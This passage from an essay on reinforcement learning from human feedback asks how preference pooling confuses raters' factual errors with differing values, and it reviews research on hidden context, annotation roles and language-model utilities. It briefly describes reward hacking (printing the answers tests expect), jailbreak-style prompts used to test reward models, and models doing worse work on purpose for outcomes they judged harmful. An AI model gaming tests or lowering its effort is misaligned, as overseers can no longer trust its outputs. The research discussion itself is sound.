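| Doubt that the treatment works | 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 90 to 10 | 2.20 |
| Care more about music | 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 60 to 40 | 0.41 |

The evidence changes the doubters' minds but not the music lovers'. This requires only the causal reading of the asymmetry thesis, which non-cognitivists and error theorists accept. A realist about final ends might add that the music lovers are mistaken too, but she would need something other than a medical trial to correct them.

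The test isn't perfect. A rater who keeps her vote may distrust the trial rather than have different ends. A music lover might also change her mind about what she wants on learning how the illness progresses, as Dewey's walker lost interest in the lake when she saw the ditch.

A developer who knew which group she had could do better than averaging the votes. She could correct the doubters, or rely on the trial instead. For the music lovers, she could train the chatbot to explain how the treatment affects the illness and hearing, and let the patient decide. Raters with either ranking could accept that reply as accurate.

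### How pooled votes rank the options

With only two replies, pooling at least favours the one that most raters prefer, but with more it may not. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study *hidden context*, which is anything that affects raters' choices but that the program has no record of, including who the rater is and what she believes. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the standard procedure ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count depends on the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

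Suppose the developer adds a third reply, which recommends a supplement that costs money and that everyone knows does nothing. The 60 raters who favour the treatment rank it first, waiting second and the supplement last. The other 40 rank waiting first, the supplement second and the treatment last, because they think the treatment would dull their hearing and bring either no benefit or one they care about less than their hearing.

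| Reply | Share against the treatment | Share against waiting | Share against the supplement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Waiting | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Supplement | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The program now rewards waiting about 0.3 more than the treatment, although 60 of the 100 raters still prefer the treatment. Adding a reply that nobody likes best has reversed the ranking. If the other 40 are doubters, the chatbot will give bad medical advice because of a false belief that most raters don't share.

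Borda counts also ignore how much an option matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose this information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 10 to the other 20%. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of votes go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

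Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no procedure relying only on such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, so the problem isn't limited to one formula. They don't conclude that averages are always better, since a system that served whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who thinks that pooling gives each person's ends their due weight is wrong about what her procedure does.

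Raters can also gain by voting insincerely. If the 60 supporters of the treatment pretended to prefer the supplement to waiting, the average for waiting would fall to 40% and the treatment would come first. Their votes between waiting and the supplement would then not show what they believe or want.

### Detecting disagreement without explaining it

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that at least shows where hidden context matters. The program learns a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that raters judged the reply by different standards or from different information.

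The researchers tested this on comparisons between chatbot replies. Raters had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the data and the less harmful one in the other half, but the program had no labels showing which was which. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the replies themselves rather than from hidden context. In one version of the method, the figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, which showed that information was missing from the combined data.

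A developer can use the ranges to make a system more cautious by scoring each reply near the bottom of its range. The researchers tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward function trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts, compared with 13% for the best cautious version. The cautious version was nearly as accurate at picking out helpful replies (66% against 68%).

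The method can't show whether a wide range comes from raters' beliefs or from their ends. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both irrational choices and differences in preference as hidden context, and in their own test the range was wide because the raters had answered different questions, not for either of those reasons. The doubters and the music lovers cast identical votes, so any method that uses only votes must treat them the same.

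Raters put the treatment either first or last, so its range would probably be wider than that of waiting, and a cautious system would lean further towards waiting. That might be reasonable if the dissenters are music lovers with a lot to lose, but if they are doubters, the system's caution gives their error more influence.

### Which disagreements count as errors

Several recent works try to separate errors from legitimate disagreement, but they don't draw the line between means and ends. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels and treats the remaining differences as valid. For example, two raters may agree that one reply is better but disagree about whether the other is "normal" or "bad". The doubters would pass this filter, because a false belief can be consistent. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), groups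 raters' mistakes and disagreements together as "label noise". It separately mentions one kind of factual mistake, preferring a fluent wrong answer, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels for it.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) isolates a mistake about means more directly. Its raters compare a risky option with a safe one, and the better choice depends on the agent's ability. A rater who overestimates the agent may choose the risky option, while a better-informed rater who wants the same result chooses the safe one. A developer could presumably correct the first rater by showing her what the agent can do.

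Other studies emphasise disagreement that isn't error. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot replies to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. Three people judged the three replies to each prompt, and each person could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to two or more judges. A system that learned only the most popular reply would discard the others, and nobody could tell from its score whether a losing reply was invalid or just less popular.

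The 79% is weak evidence of shared standards. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, because they show some of the standards people used. One of the paper's examples concerns the year of Malaysia's independence. Some people may answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They interpret the question differently, but they needn't disagree about any historical fact or about what is worth wanting.

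Raters' written reasons could also help separate their beliefs from their ends, although people don't always know or admit why they prefer something. A music lover who feels awkward about putting music before health might say instead that she doubts the treatment works.

People can also easily mistake a disagreement about means for one about values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes disagreements among mental health experts as "framework-based and normative" and attributes them to different clinical philosophies, which averaging the experts' scores would hide. But a clinical philosophy usually includes beliefs about what helps patients. Two therapists may both want a patient to recover but disagree about whether a blunt or a gentle reply would help, and one of them could be wrong even if no study has yet shown which.

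Some votes express neither a belief nor an end. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people sometimes answer without an underlying preference. If 20 raters firmly favoured the treatment and the other 80 chose at random, the result would again be about 60 to 40. Asking the same raters twice would help identify those who chose at random, since doubters and music lovers would mostly repeat their answers.

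The treatment example calls for an experiment in which raters vote, learn the relevant facts and vote again. The shopping study that used hindsight simulation came close, with ratings before and after the outcome. But the researchers supplied each shopper's end, so the study couldn't show how much disagreement remains when people know the facts and have different ends.

### Tasks with checkable answers

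For some tasks, developers do not need raters. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or check whether a piece of code passes a set of tests, and reward the system accordingly. For tone, tact or the quality of an essay, developers still rely on people's judgements or on a model trained to predict them. This looks like the asymmetry thesis in practice, with facts deciding some rewards and attitudes deciding the rest.

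The distinction between tasks a program can check and tasks that need human raters only partly matches the distinction between means and ends. A checkable task resembles a judgement about means, because someone fixes the goal in advance and the program measures whether the system achieved it. But many judgements about means are hard to check. It may take thirty years to find out whether a retirement plan works, so developers have to ask raters what they expect. The tasks left to raters therefore include questions about both means and ends.

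The checkable side also involves judgements about ends. Somebody has to decide that passing the tests is what matters, rather than, say, writing code that other people can read. Passing tests is normally valuable only as a sign that the code will work. If the reward depends on the tests alone, a system can earn it by detecting them and printing the expected answers. The system is then rewarded for a means as if it were an end, although no rater has misjudged anything. Whether a task falls on the checkable side depends more on how easy it is to verify than on whether it concerns means or ends.

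Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, suggests three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own preferences to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Coyne thinks the right role depends mainly on what kind of standard, if any, could settle the question raters are asked, and calls this "effectively a metaethical question".

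| Question | Role that Coyne recommends | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about the facts | The answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about the community's views | The community's standards settle it |
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extension of the designers' preferences | There is no fact to find, and it is their product |
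| Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | Authority | There is a fact about who won, but declining to say raises a question of democratic legitimacy |

The same 60 votes are evidence of different things depending on whether raters are judging means or choosing ends. If each of 101 raters independently had a 60% chance of being right about a dose, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Taking a vote is then a good way to find the answer, although it fails if many raters have read the same false article. When raters differ over ends, as music lovers might, a majority is evidence only of what most of them want. It might still have authority, but only if the raters fairly represent the people affected.

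Coyne warns against mixing incompatible roles for raters. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models in 2022, it used agreement with the designers to select raters, with a threshold of 75%. This makes sense if raters are meant to extend the designers' preferences, but if they are meant to represent the public, it excludes people for having different ends.

Coyne recommends a separate procedure for each kind of question. A developer might ask doctors whether the treatment works and ask patients how much they care about their hearing. Someone must then decide how to combine the answers, and Coyne accepts that this raises the same choice of roles. The proposal doesn't depend on the asymmetry thesis, since a realist could ask raters for evidence about final ends too, though she would have to say who counts as an expert on them.

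### Whether language models rate means by their results

Votes that mix judgements about means and ends can also shape what a system itself appears to prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. A larger model played six citizens for each question, with profiles drawn from US census data. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91%. But many of the choices concerned policies such as a carbon tax, which people may support or oppose because of what they expect it to do. The training target recorded how many citizens voted each way, but not their reasons.

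Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether language models rate some states as means. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and fitted a numerical *utility* to each outcome. For the test of means, they wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two possible starting states and two possible final states. In one, working hard for a promotion makes promotion more likely.

The researchers then looked for rewards for the two final states that would explain all four utilities. Suppose the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0. If one starting state leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time, the starting states should be worth 7 and 2. A model that reversed those two values would fit badly, as would one that rated hard work above the promotion. The researchers called the size of the mismatch the instrumentality loss.

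The loss fell substantially as models became more capable. As a check, the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, under which hard work made promotion less likely, and the loss was much higher. So the good fit didn't come only from having rewards to adjust. The models' ratings also followed the way things like hard work and promotion are usually connected.

This is weaker than showing that a model values hard work *because* it leads to promotion. People often praise hard work in writing, and a model could learn to rate it fairly highly from that alone. A better test, like the one that distinguished Alice's reasons for eating vegetables, is whether a model would stop preferring hard work in a particular company if it learned that hard work doesn't help there. The check with unrealistic probabilities doesn't show whether it would. If the models had adjusted their ratings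 to those probabilities, the loss would have been low. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the results provide little direct evidence about current systems.

Critics have mostly attacked the way Mazeika and colleagues elicited preferences, which was the same in the test of means as in the rest of the study. The study had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave the same model a neutral option, and it chose that option in every comparison between countries. Without the option, it again appeared to favour some countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that 24 models, when allowed a neutral answer about their stated preferences, gave one between 48% and 100% of the time.

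Mazeika and colleagues partly anticipated this. They asked each question in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. They also noted that a model's choices may show a bias even when its answer to a direct question is that it has none. That is possible, but the neutral answer could equally be the more accurate one, and the forced choice could be an artefact. The objection makes the utilities used in the test of means less secure, though it doesn't refute the test.

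Another criticism is that the models only stated their preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out, or at least begin, the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences, so this part of the earlier finding doesn't depend on hypothetical questions. But the experiment didn't test whether models choose tasks for their consequences.

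Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, come closer to that question. They confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences between outcomes. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. For a system that cared about the outcome, writing well would be a means to it. But entries for outcomes a model had ranked high beat entries for outcomes it had ranked low only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

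The models could have written better, since urging them to try harder produced the better entry in 77% of comparisons. The prize did affect their work, which got worse when winning would fund something harmful. They may not have treated the offer as real, or their training may have made them react to harmful causes without weighing consequences. In either case, the models did not work harder for the outcomes they ranked highest in the forced choices.
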